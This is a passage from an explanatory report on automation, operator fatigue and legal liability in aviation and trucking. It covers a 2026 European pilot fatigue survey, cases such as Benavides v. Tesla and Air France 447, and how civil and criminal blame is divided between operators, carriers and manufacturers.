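Many European pilots nevertheless worry about refusing. The ECA commissioned Baines Simmons, an aviation consultancy, to analyse an online survey that ran from 4 August to 7 September 2026. The survey's central questions received 7,198 responses (EconoTimes, *European Pilot Survey Finds Fatigue Often Goes Unreported*, 2026) from pilots in 32 countries (Walsh, *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, 2026).

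| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Usually fly without reporting it when fatigue makes them unfit | 24.2% |
| Usually report fatigue when it makes them unfit | 37.2% |
| Usually report sick instead | 16.8% |
| Flew at least once in three months while too tired to work | 52% |
| Used commander's discretion at least once in four weeks | 38.3% |
| At least slightly concerned about consequences if they refused an extension | 69.1% |
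| Trust their airline's fatigue reporting system | 11.9% |

Several news reports said that 76.8 per cent of respondents had briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit within four weeks. EconoTimes explains that the question combined brief sleep with nodding and difficulty staying alert, so the share who slept is unknown.

A union federation that campaigns for stricter fatigue rules paid for the survey, and pilots chose whether to take part. Those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, which would make the percentages too high for European pilots as a whole. The survey still gives a minimum number of affected pilots. If the answers are honest and nobody replied twice, about 1,740 pilots usually fly unfit without reporting it, and nearly 5,000 are at least somewhat concerned about refusing an extension, which is enough for regulators to take seriously.

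The survey measured pilots' fear of sanctions, not how often airlines impose them. Boese (2026), in *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*, reports that fear of the employer's reaction was the main reason pilots gave for flying on. The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* reports that 40 per cent of respondents at Spanish airlines regularly flew while fatigued, compared with 10 per cent at British ones. Self-selection cannot explain that gap if British and Spanish pilots were equally likely to answer because of a grievance.

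Trust in the reporting systems has hardly changed since the ECA's previous survey, when it was 12 per cent, according to ETSC's *Survey raises concerns over commercial pilot fatigue in Europe* (2023). Use of commander's discretion seems to have increased much more. According to Salzburger Nachrichten's *Europäische Piloten laut Umfrage oft übermüdet im Cockpit*, nearly one in five respondents in 2023 had used it in the previous four weeks. That is about half the 2026 share. Different pilots answered each time, so part of the increase may be due to who took part.

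A June 2026 EASA study found that crew fatigue and communication issues were the most consistent warning signs for safety, according to ETF's *EASA report highlights fatigue and communication issues key aviation safety concerns*. In the study, EASA also acknowledged weaknesses in the official data on reported events. If pilots don't report fatigue, those data will understate it, and airlines will keep using rosters that look safe in the software.

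### The US Airways fuel dispute

In July 2008, when jet fuel had become the airline industry's largest expense, US Airways ordered eight senior captains to attend extra training. They had been adding 10 to 15 minutes' worth of fuel on ocean crossings, according to their union, as reported in Aircrew Buzz's *US Airways pilots' union in dispute with management over fuel issue* (2008). The union argued that a captain who did badly in the training's simulator sessions could lose the right to fly.

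The union, which represented 5,200 pilots, bought a full-page advertisement in USA Today. It accused the airline of threatening captains with "termination of their careers" if they did not reduce fuel, according to ABC7 New York's *Pilots claim pressure to reduce fuel* (2008). James Ray, a captain and union spokesman, said the airline was trying to make an example of the eight.

US Airways denied that the training was a punishment. Its spokesman said in HeraldNet's *Commercial pilots say they are pressured to cut back on fuel* that the airline already required 60 to 90 minutes of extra fuel, and that these captains routinely carried more. The airline wanted to know what they were seeing that it wasn't. Its dispatchers, who belonged to a different union, called the pilots' claims "nothing more than hot air", according to Aviation Week's *Other News* (2008).

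The FAA saw no evidence of violations and said that pilots had the final say on extra fuel. Its spokeswoman cited the 45-minute reserve, which is the domestic rule. For international flights, 14 CFR 121.645 normally requires jets to carry enough fuel for an extra 10 per cent of the flight time, for reaching an alternate airport and for 30 minutes of holding. For an eight-hour crossing, this comes to 78 minutes plus the fuel to the alternate. The airline's 60 to 90 minutes may therefore have been less generous than it sounded, depending on what that figure included.

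US Airways had a legitimate reason to ask why eight captains regularly carried more fuel than their colleagues on the same routes, since they had either noticed something or were wasting money. It could have asked them, or compared their fuel on arrival with everyone else's. A simulator session tests how well a captain flies, and the airline could learn very little from it about why the captain wanted more fuel. US Airways also gave its other captains a reason to accept the computed figure, whether or not it meant to, because it chose a test that a captain could fail.

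The captains would have had an arguable but difficult AIR21 case. A test that puts a pilot's licence at risk resembles the referral in *Petitt*. But adding fuel is not a report of a violation, so they would have needed evidence that they had told the airline about a safety problem.

### What a captain should record

A captain who rejects a software figure today should create that evidence before departure. Suppose the plan for a flight to Boston leaves 2,000 pounds of fuel above the legal minimum and the aircraft burns 200 pounds a minute while holding. The captain could send the dispatcher this message:

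> The plan leaves 2,000 pounds above the legal minimum, or about 10 minutes of holding. The latest forecast has thunderstorms at our arrival time, and Boston already has 25-minute delays. I don't think the flight is safe with that margin, and under 121.647 we have to allow for the delays. Please add 3,000 pounds, or tell me what information you have that I haven't seen.

The message separates the legal minimum from the margin above it, which was the main issue in the case of Delta flight 1966. It also gives a reason specific to that day. A captain who adds 15 minutes on every flight without explanation will seem to be acting out of habit, which the airline can fairly question.

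The captain should keep:

- each version of the flight plan and release, with the software's figure and the final one;
- the forecast and delay information, with the time of issue;
- the dispatcher's reply;
- the fuel remaining on landing, and any holding or diversion;
- a note of any later conversation with a manager, written the same day.

If the storm misses Boston and the plane lands with the extra fuel unused, the captain's request was not necessarily wrong, because the captain had to decide from the forecast.

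Captains should promptly save copies of flight records, as far as company rules allow. US airlines must keep dispatch releases and flight plans for only three months, and records of radio contact with a flight for only 30 days. If a captain files a complaint near the end of the 90-day filing period, some of the best evidence may already be gone.

If a manager objects, the captain should reply in writing, repeat the safety reason and name the rule. The captain can give the same facts to people outside the chain of command by filing an ASAP report, or an occurrence report in Europe. If a US airline then tells the captain on 3 February 2027 to take a simulator test, the captain should file a complaint with OSHA by 4 May. The 90-day filing period generally starts on the day the airline announces the test, so a captain who waits for the result may miss the deadline.

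## Who pays after a crash

An injured person can usually sue the operator, the operator's employer and the manufacturer, but has to prove something different against each. In most US states, a jury then gives each party a percentage of the blame and divides the damages to match, a system called comparative fault. Some treaties and European laws instead make an airline, a vehicle's keeper or a manufacturer pay without proof that anyone was careless.

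Suppose a truck on an American interstate is using Level 2 assistance. At roadworks the system follows the old lane markings, and the truck hits a car. The truck driver was reading a text message, and the car driver was speeding. Two other drivers had already reported the same fault on that truck. The car driver's losses come to $10 million.

### What the claimant has to prove

The claim against the truck driver is for negligence, so the claimant must show that the driver took less care than a reasonable driver would have and that this caused the injuries. Carelessness is easy to show here, because a Level 2 driver must watch the road and federal rules forbid commercial drivers from texting while driving. Many states treat breaking a safety rule as negligence in itself, or at least as evidence of it. Causation may be harder to show. If the truck swerved half a second before the impact, even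 an attentive driver could not have prevented the crash, so the texting did not cause it.

Under vicarious liability, the carrier must pay for its driver's negligence if the driver was doing the job at the time. But if the driver was not negligent, the claimant cannot recover on this basis, because software is not an employee whose carelessness the law can attribute to the carrier. As automation does more of the driving, claimants will more often need one of the other claims.

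The carrier can also be negligent itself, for example by failing to train its drivers on the system or, as here, by sending out a truck after two reports of a fault. In some states, a carrier that admits vicarious liability can have the claim for its own negligence dismissed, since it will pay the driver's share anyway. Claimants usually resist, because jurors who hear that a company ignored warnings tend to award more.

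The driver remains personally liable as well. However, the carrier's insurance normally covers its drivers, and few of them could pay a large judgment.

Against the manufacturer, the claimant can usually rely on product liability, which requires proof of a defect that caused the injury. US courts use two main tests for a defective design. Tesla (2025) set out Florida's versions in a court filing:

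- The consumer-expectations test asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- The risk-utility test asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether the product was not reasonably safe without it.

In Florida, the jury must judge the design by the technology available when the manufacturer made the product, not when the crash happened. For the truck, the claimant might propose software that alerts the driver and slows the vehicle when the lane markings conflict with a line of cones. The manufacturer would reply that nobody sold such a system at the time, or that it would have braked unnecessarily elsewhere.

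A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn users of a danger. Some claimants have tried to extend this duty to warn into a duty to train users. *Cleared for Take-Off*, an article by the law firm BLG, describes *Glorvigen v. Cirrus*, a case about the crash of a small private aircraft in poor weather. The claimants said better training on the autopilot would have helped the pilot escape the weather. The manufacturer accepted that it had a duty to warn, but persuaded Minnesota's courts that it had no duty to make its customers proficient pilots.

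### Overriding the automation and trusting it

Courts ask what a reasonable operator would have done with the time and information available. An operator can therefore be liable whether they followed the automation or overrode it. Many states also let a jury make allowance for a sudden emergency that the operator did not create.

Suppose emergency braking reacts to a real queue of cars, and the driver cancels it because the same system had wrongly braked for three bridges that morning. The driver was negligent if the queue was in plain view, but if it was just over the brow of a hill, the false alarms make the driver's decision easier to defend. The false alarms also strengthen the case against the manufacturer, which could have foreseen that drivers would stop trusting the system.

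A driver who relies on a system that makes a mistake has a poor defence at Level 2 and a much better one at Level 3, where the user is allowed to look away from the road.

Courts have dealt with autopilots in this way since the 1950s. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) traces the history of these cases. In *Klein v. United States*, a small aircraft crashed while landing in the turbulence behind a large jet. The claimant blamed the air traffic controllers, but the court blamed the pilot, partly because he had not switched on an autopilot that would have corrected for the turbulence. In a 1981 case, a court also held a pilot responsible after he flew into cloud without using his autopilot and spiralled to the ground.

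In *Nelson v. American Airlines*, the autopilot suddenly pitched the aircraft and injured a passenger, a day after mechanics had replaced one of the autopilot's parts. The jury cleared the airline, but a California appeal court reversed the verdict in 1968 and held that the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable. The ruling is closer to a presumption of negligence than to strict liability, as Elish and Hwang call it, because an airline that proved this would win. According to BLG, the appeal court thought the mechanics might have made mistakes installing the part or in earlier maintenance.

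Manufacturers have usually done well in court. After a passenger aircraft hit a mountain, the claimants in *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* argued that the crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot with an unguarded switch. In 1962 a federal court cleared the autopilot's maker, Bendix, because its manual warned about the switch. The court treated the warning as a kind of guard, which is hard to accept, since a warning in a manual doesn't stop anyone from hitting a switch by accident. Many courts today would ask whether Bendix could reasonably have fitted a cover.

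The claimants in *Ferguson v. Bombardier* blamed the autopilot for a crash that killed all 21 people on a military transport aircraft. They lost for lack of evidence, as the court excluded their expert's testimony about defects. Other evidence showed that the aircraft was badly loaded and that a pilot had upset its balance further by walking back to the toilet in turbulence. By contrast, the claimants in *Federal Insurance v. Piper Aircraft* showed that the autopilot had been engaged and had malfunctioned, and an appeal court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer.

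Elish and Hwang conclude that the human operator becomes a "liability sponge", taking the blame for what designers and software did. Their cases only partly support this. The pilots in *Klein* and the 1981 case had autopilots they could have used, and in *Nelson* the airline was the defendant. When an airline pilot is negligent, the airline's insurer normally pays, so the pilot mainly risks losing a licence or, in some countries, being prosecuted.

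A human is easier to blame than a machine when there is little evidence. There is also a weakness in how regulators decide what a pilot can be expected to do. FAA guidance from 2011 on smaller aircraft gave the pilot three seconds to start correcting an autopilot malfunction in cruise, and one second on approach. Two aviation lawyers looked for a study behind these times and could not find one, and neither could a later search. A manufacturer that meets such a standard can argue that its autopilot was safe and the pilot was too slow.

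Lawsuits may also do little to improve designs. In the law thesis *Failsafe?*, Hochman (2016) argues that the industry still has little motivation to fix problems with automation, despite the threat of catastrophic litigation.

### China Airlines flight 140

On 26 April 1994 the first officer of China Airlines flight 140 was flying an Airbus A300-600R by hand towards Nagoya, Japan. He accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sets the automation to abandon the landing and climb. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) is the official account of what followed.

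1. The engines gained power and the aircraft rose above its approach path.
2. The crew engaged the autopilot, which was in go-around mode and tried to climb.
3. The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to continue the landing. On this aircraft, pushing did not disconnect the autopilot in that mode.
4. The autopilot countered him by moving the horizontal stabiliser almost to its nose-up limit.
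5. The crew disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was.
6. The captain took over and tried to climb away. The extra thrust raised the nose to more than 50 degrees, and the aircraft stalled.

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board. Airbus knew about the problem from earlier incidents in which crews had fought the autopilot in the same way. In 1993 it had recommended, but not required, that airlines install a modification that would make the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard enough on the controls. China Airlines had not yet modified this aircraft.

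The airline first offered victims $150,000 each to settle out of court, while relatives wanted $800,000, in line with Japanese awards for road accidents, Paul Lewis reported for FlightGlobal. A group of 315 claimants then sued the airline and Airbus for a combined ¥25 billion, and 79 of them settled before the judgment (The Japan Times, 2003). In December 2003 the Nagoya District Court cleared Airbus but ordered the airline to pay the remaining 236 claimants a total of ¥5.026 billion, about ¥21 million each, or roughly $200,000 at the time. The airline decided not to appeal (The Japan Times, 2004). One family appealed the ruling on Airbus, and the Nagoya High Court cleared the company again in 2008.

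The older air treaty that governed the flight limited an airline's liability to a low sum unless its staff had been reckless. The claimants therefore had good reason to stress how badly the pilots had behaved, and the court found that the crew had been reckless. But stressing the pilots' behaviour probably made it harder to blame the aircraft's design. The claimants also could not use Japan's product liability law, which covers only products delivered since July 1995, so they had the harder task of proving that Airbus had been negligent.

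The airline deserved much of the blame, since it employed the crew and had not made a modification that Airbus recommended. Airbus paid nothing, which is harder to justify, because it knew that pilots instinctively push against an autopilot that is climbing when they want to land, and it had a remedy. The same design would be very difficult to defend under the current US certification standard for autopilots.

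### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a car case, shows how an American jury can divide the blame between a driver and the maker of a Level 2 system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

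The claimants said that the car had three design defects, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists in the course of defending Tesla:

- Autopilot worked on roads for which Tesla had not designed it.
- The car did not use a camera to check that the driver was watching the road.
- The automatic braking did not react to obstacles outside the car's lane.

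Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce added that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false braking and more rear-end collisions. The complaints about the Freightliner Cascadia show that this danger is real, but the Chamber's objection applies to only one of the three proposed changes. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee might have kept looking ahead, or he might have reached for the phone anyway, and the jury had to decide which was more likely.

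In August 2025 it put 67 per cent of the blame on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. It awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and Angulo $70 million. Tesla's share of this compensation was as follows:

| | Total losses | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |

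The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla does not have to pay McGee's share of the compensation, which was about $86 million. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the claimants.

The result would have been very different if McGee had been the plaintiff. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states, a driver who is 67 per cent to blame recovers nothing. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, so a verdict for bystanders does not mean that many drivers' families would win. A truck driver hurt while supervising a Level 2 system would face the same obstacle in suing the manufacturer. Workers' compensation normally pays an injured employee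 regardless of fault, but it covers only part of the loss and prevents most claims against the employer.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The claimants replied in September that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's latest arguments.

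Even if Tesla loses on liability, it may not have to pay the full amount. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The cap would be $387 million if based on the full $129 million in compensation, well above the punitive award. Basing it only on Tesla's share would lower the cap to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. Tesla also wants the court to reduce the compensation so that its share is $23 million, and to limit punitive damages to the same amount, for a total of about $46 million.

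### Dividing $10 million

Suppose the jury in the truck crash puts 60 per cent of the blame on the truck driver, 30 per cent on the manufacturer and 10 per cent on the claimant for speeding. The claimant bears $1 million of the $10 million loss and can recover up to $9 million.

How much of this the claimant receives depends on the state's rule for defendants who can't pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the carrier owes $6 million for its driver and the manufacturer $3 million. Under joint liability, the claimant can collect the whole $9 million from either defendant, and whoever pays can try to recover the other's share.

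Federal rules require a carrier hauling ordinary freight for hire between states to have at least $750,000 in insurance or other financial security. This is an eighth of what the carrier owes for its driver. The minimum has not risen since the 1980s, although it is up to $5 million for some hazardous loads and many carriers buy more than they have to. If this carrier has only the minimum and no other assets, the two rules produce these results:

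| | Several liability | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier pays | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |
| Manufacturer pays | $3 million | $8.25 million |
| Claimant receives | $3.75 million | $9 million |

Many states combine the two rules. In some, only a defendant with more than half of the blame is jointly liable. Here that would be the carrier, so the claimant would gain the right to collect $9 million from a company that has only $750,000. The manufacturer would still owe $3 million.

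This gives an injured person a strong reason to pursue the manufacturer even when the driver was mostly to blame. In a state with several liability, the injured person can recover another $1 million for every ten percentage points of blame that their lawyer shifts from the driver to the manufacturer.

### Paying without proof of fault

Passengers on international flights rarely have to prove negligence. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must pay for a passenger's death or bodily injury caused by an accident on board or while boarding or leaving the aircraft. Courts define an accident as an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger, which would include the sudden dives of Qantas flight 72.

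The airline cannot avoid liability for the first 151,880 special drawing rights of a passenger's losses. This unit is based on several currencies, and the amount was worth a little over $200,000 in late 2026. The airline must also pay proven losses above that amount unless it shows that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. If a faulty autopilot injures a passenger and causes $1 million in losses, the airline can avoid paying about $800,000 of that if it proves that the manufacturer was solely to blame. If the passenger was partly at fault, for example by ignoring an order to fasten a seat belt, the airline can reduce what it owes, even for the first $200,000 or so.

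The Montreal Convention does not allow punitive damages, and a passenger must sue within two years. The treaty covers only claims against airlines, so a passenger can still sue the manufacturer under ordinary law. It does not cover domestic flights in the United States, but the EU applies the treaty's rules to domestic flights by EU airlines.

Germany makes the keeper of a vehicle pay for injuries that its operation causes, even if nobody was careless. The keeper is whoever has the use of the vehicle and bears its costs, which for a truck is usually the carrier. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, and a software fault does not count as one. The driver is also liable unless they can prove they were not at fault. An injured person can claim directly against the vehicle's insurer.

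These rules suit automated driving well. If a Level 3 system hits someone while the user is lawfully looking away, the keeper has to pay even if the user can prove they did nothing wrong. Germany limits the keeper's liability for death and injury to €5 million per accident, or €10 million if the use of an automated system at Level 3 or above caused the harm. If several victims lose €8 million in total, the keeper must pay all of it under the higher limit, but after a Level 2 crash the victims would have to prove fault under the Civil Code to recover the last €3 million.

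The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that manufacturers place on the market after 9 December 2026. Trucks already on the road mostly stay under the 1985 directive. Under both, the injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. The new directive makes several changes that matter for automation:

- Software counts as a product, whether a manufacturer builds it into a truck or supplies it separately.
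- A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that a later update causes, or that a missing safety update leaves in place.
- If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

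The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. A driver's share of the blame does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, though the manufacturer may later recover some of the money from the driver or carrier. If the truck crash happened in an EU country, the manufacturer could have to pay the claimant the whole 90 per cent. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the carrier could not use it to recover the cost of its truck.

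| Regime | Who pays | What the injured person must prove | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Convention | The airline | An accident and a bodily injury | Above 151,880 special drawing rights, the airline can show that it was not negligent |
| German road law | The keeper, and the driver unless not at fault | That the vehicle's operation caused the injury | €5 million, or €10 million for automated driving |
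| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the damage, with help from presumptions | No financial cap; the claimant's own fault can reduce the sum |

### Recorded data and who holds it

Recorded data is often the deciding evidence on whether the operator or the automation caused a crash. The most useful records show which system was engaged, what it detected, when it warned the operator, and what the operator did with the controls.

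| Record | Who holds it after a crash | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | The accident investigators, then the airline | At least the last 25 hours |
| Cockpit voice recorder | The same | At least two hours on most US airliners |
| Truck driver's electronic log | The carrier | Six months |
| Truck's engine, braking and camera data | The carrier, manufacturer or supplier | Varies; the truck may overwrite it within days |
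| German record of automated driving | The keeper or manufacturer | Six months, or three years after an accident |

The NTSB publishes much of the factual evidence from an aircraft accident, but US law bars claimants from using its conclusions about the cause in a civil case and restricts their use of cockpit voice recordings. No US federal rule requires a crash recorder in a heavy truck, so the evidence depends largely on what the manufacturer and carrier chose to install. German law requires a Level 3 vehicle to record each change of control between the user and the system, each takeover request and each technical fault. The keeper must ensure that an injured person who needs these records for a claim receives them.

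The evidence in *Benavides* was nearly lost. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report that the car sent its sensor data to Tesla straight after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. Someone at Tesla probably deleted the company's copy later. A police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The police kept the computers, and in 2024 a hacker working for the claimants found the data on a copy of one of them. Tesla then acknowledged that its servers had held the data all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any attempt to hide it.

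The data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at 62 mph was 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before the impact. Tesla used the video to argue that McGee had time to react, while the claimants argued it showed that the car had detected the danger and failed to warn him. An attentive driver would not have needed to rely on those two seconds, since signs and reflectors marked the end of the road. But the recording also makes it harder to argue that the car could not have detected anything there.

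Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered it to pay the claimants' costs of recovering the data. Electrek later reported that she had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations, but it seems to have confused two cases. The sanctions reported that month in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025) came from a Florida state judge and concerned documents about vehicle testing.

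A claimant's lawyer should write to the carrier or airline, the manufacturer and any software supplier within days, asking each to preserve its data. An insurer may also write off the vehicle and sell it for scrap. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to tell their insurer to hold the wreck until they know what happened. Drivers and pilots should ask for the same, since a record of the system's mistake may be their best defence. Nobody should switch the computers back on before an expert has copied their data, because this can trigger a software update that overwrites the evidence.

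## When operators are prosecuted or lose their licences

To convict an operator after a fatal crash, a prosecutor usually has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the operator was seriously careless or reckless, and that this caused the death. Automation rarely excuses someone whose job was to watch it, but it can make both points harder to prove. Licensing authorities can act on weaker evidence. Britain has passed a law that will protect some people in automated vehicles from prosecution, but the protection was not yet in force in late 2026.

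### What a prosecutor has to prove

Ordinary negligence is enough for a civil claim but often not for a conviction. In much of the United States, criminal negligence means failing to notice a serious risk when the failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. Recklessness means knowingly taking such a risk. Some countries, including Japan, punish ordinary negligence if it kills someone.

Automation changes what counts as careless because it changes the operator's job. A Level 2 driver must watch the road, so watching a video is hardly more excusable with the system on than off. Where the law lets a Level 3 user look away, a prosecutor would need to show some other failure, such as ignoring a takeover request.

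Recklessness depends on what the operator knew. A driver who has dismissed several warnings to watch the road will struggle to deny knowing the risk, while one whose employer said the system would stop for any obstacle can deny it more credibly.

Causation often depends on how many seconds the hazard was in view. If an attentive driver in a truck at 65 mph takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 14.5 feet per second squared, the truck stops in about 455 feet. That driver would have avoided a stopped car that was in view for six seconds, or 570 feet. With only three seconds' view, the driver would still have hit the car at about 48 mph. In that case, the prosecutor would have to prove that the victim would have survived the slower crash.

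A charge of endangerment avoids this problem, because the prosecutor has to prove only that the operator created a danger.

### How countries differ

Choi's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Criminal liability of pilots in aviation accident cases* (2025), compares the law in the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea. In the United States, the FAA's flight rules are administrative, so breaking one is not in itself a crime. A prosecutor needs a criminal statute, such as the federal manslaughter law or the law against operating a passenger aircraft while drunk.

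A co-pilot named Cope, who flew from Austin to Denver under the influence of alcohol in 2009, argued that he had broken only an FAA rule. The court agreed that this breach was not a crime, but upheld his conviction under a separate criminal statute. In a 2018 case under the same statute, a captain named Fitzgerald argued that he had not "operated" his aircraft because he had only prepared it for departure while drunk. The court disagreed, partly because he had programmed the flight management system. Setting up an aircraft's automation on the ground can therefore count as operating it under this statute.

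Under 49 USC 521, a knowing and wilful breach of the federal truck safety rules can be a crime. A carrier's managers can go to prison for up to a year, but an employed driver faces only a fine of up to $2,500, and only if the driver's conduct led or could have led to death or serious injury. States can still prosecute the driver for homicide.

British law makes it a crime to endanger an aircraft negligently or recklessly, even if nobody is hurt. Choi describes the "November Oscar" case, named after the last letters of a British Airways Boeing 747's registration. In November 1989, the plane's captain, Stewart, was flying from Bahrain to London with little rest and a co-pilot who had been ill. In thick fog at Heathrow, he attempted a kind of landing he had never done before. The autopilot failed to line the aircraft up with the runway, and Stewart abandoned the approach so late that he almost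 hit a hotel roof. He landed safely on the second attempt. In 1991, a jury convicted him of negligently endangering his passengers but acquitted him of endangering people on the ground, and the judge fined him £2,000.

Stewart's mistake was to keep using the automation for too long. An American prosecutor would have had no obvious charge to bring against him, though the FAA could have suspended his pilot certificate.

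Choi suggests that British prosecutors will usually prefer these aviation offences to the general criminal law, but they may use both after a fatal crash. When a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people, prosecutors charged the pilot, Andrew Hill, with manslaughter by gross negligence as well as endangering an aircraft. A jury acquitted him in 2019.

Pilots can also face prosecution in a country whose view of an accident differs from their own government's. In September 2006 two American pilots were flying an Embraer business jet over Brazil when it collided with a Gol Boeing 737, killing all 154 people on the airliner. The business jet's transponder was not transmitting, so neither aircraft's collision avoidance system could prevent the crash. Brazilian investigators thought the pilots had accidentally changed the transponder's setting and not noticed. The NTSB put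 more emphasis on the air traffic controllers.

Brazil convicted both pilots and a controller of endangering air transport. The United States took no enforcement action against the pilots. Seven years after the accident, Brazil complained to ICAO that this breached the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which requires countries to prosecute people who break the rules of the air. The United States replied that too much time had passed. The two countries agreed to set up a working group, which was still discussing the treaty's meaning in 2024.

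### The captain who overrode the autopilot

On 8 June 1997 Japan Airlines flight 706, an MD-11, was descending towards Nagoya with its autopilot on when it began to exceed its speed limit. According to the official investigation, the captain pulled back on the control column, the autopilot disconnected, and the nose rose sharply. The aircraft then pitched up and down repeatedly, injuring several people. A flight attendant died of her injuries about 20 months later.

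Prosecutors charged the captain with professional negligence causing death and injury. Their case relied heavily on the investigators' report, although under ICAO's rules such reports are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The Nagoya District Court acquitted him in 2004, and the Nagoya High Court upheld the acquittal in 2007.

Pulling the column was a natural way to slow the aircraft, and the aircraft's violent response caused the injuries. A conviction for negligence in Japan requires that the accused could have foreseen the harm. A captain could hardly have foreseen it unless someone had taught him how the MD-11 behaved when a pilot overpowered its autopilot. The crew of an American Airlines MD-11 had a similar upset in 1996, so the manufacturer and the airlines seem better placed than any one captain to foresee the danger.

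Despite the acquittal, pilots could still be prosecuted in some cases for overriding the automation. If a captain disconnected a working autopilot to show off a steep turn, for example, the harm would be easy to foresee.

### Air France 447: convicting the companies

On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

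The stall warning made the crew's task harder. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings at very low speeds, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning came back.

The pilots were dead, so French prosecutors could pursue only the companies and other people involved. Since 2000, French law has required a serious fault to convict an individual who caused a death only indirectly, but ordinary negligence is still enough to convict a company.

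Air France had known about problems with the tubes but postponed replacing them while it waited for a recommendation from Airbus, according to razomua.media's *17 years after AF447 disaster*. Investigating judges closed the case in 2019, and prosecutors had to appeal to get a trial. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies because the prosecution had not proved a direct causal link between their conduct and the crash.

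The Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 21 May 2026 and convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). That is less than €1,000 per company for each person killed. Both companies said they would appeal. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court blamed them for not dealing sooner with known risks, including icing of the tubes and inadequate pilot training.

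The two courts disagreed about causation. The stronger argument is that if a company knows airspeed readings can fail and doesn't train its pilots for it, some of them will probably respond badly, and their mistake is then part of the danger the company created. The opposing argument is that the crash happened because the crew mishandled a brief loss of readings that other crews had survived. The appeal court's word "solely" is harder to accept, since French investigators found that the crew had reacted incorrectly. A conviction requires only that a company's negligence was one cause.

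### Boeing and its chief technical pilot

After the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by hiding information about MCAS, the system that had pushed each aircraft's nose down. They charged nobody with causing the deaths. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company complied with the agreement.

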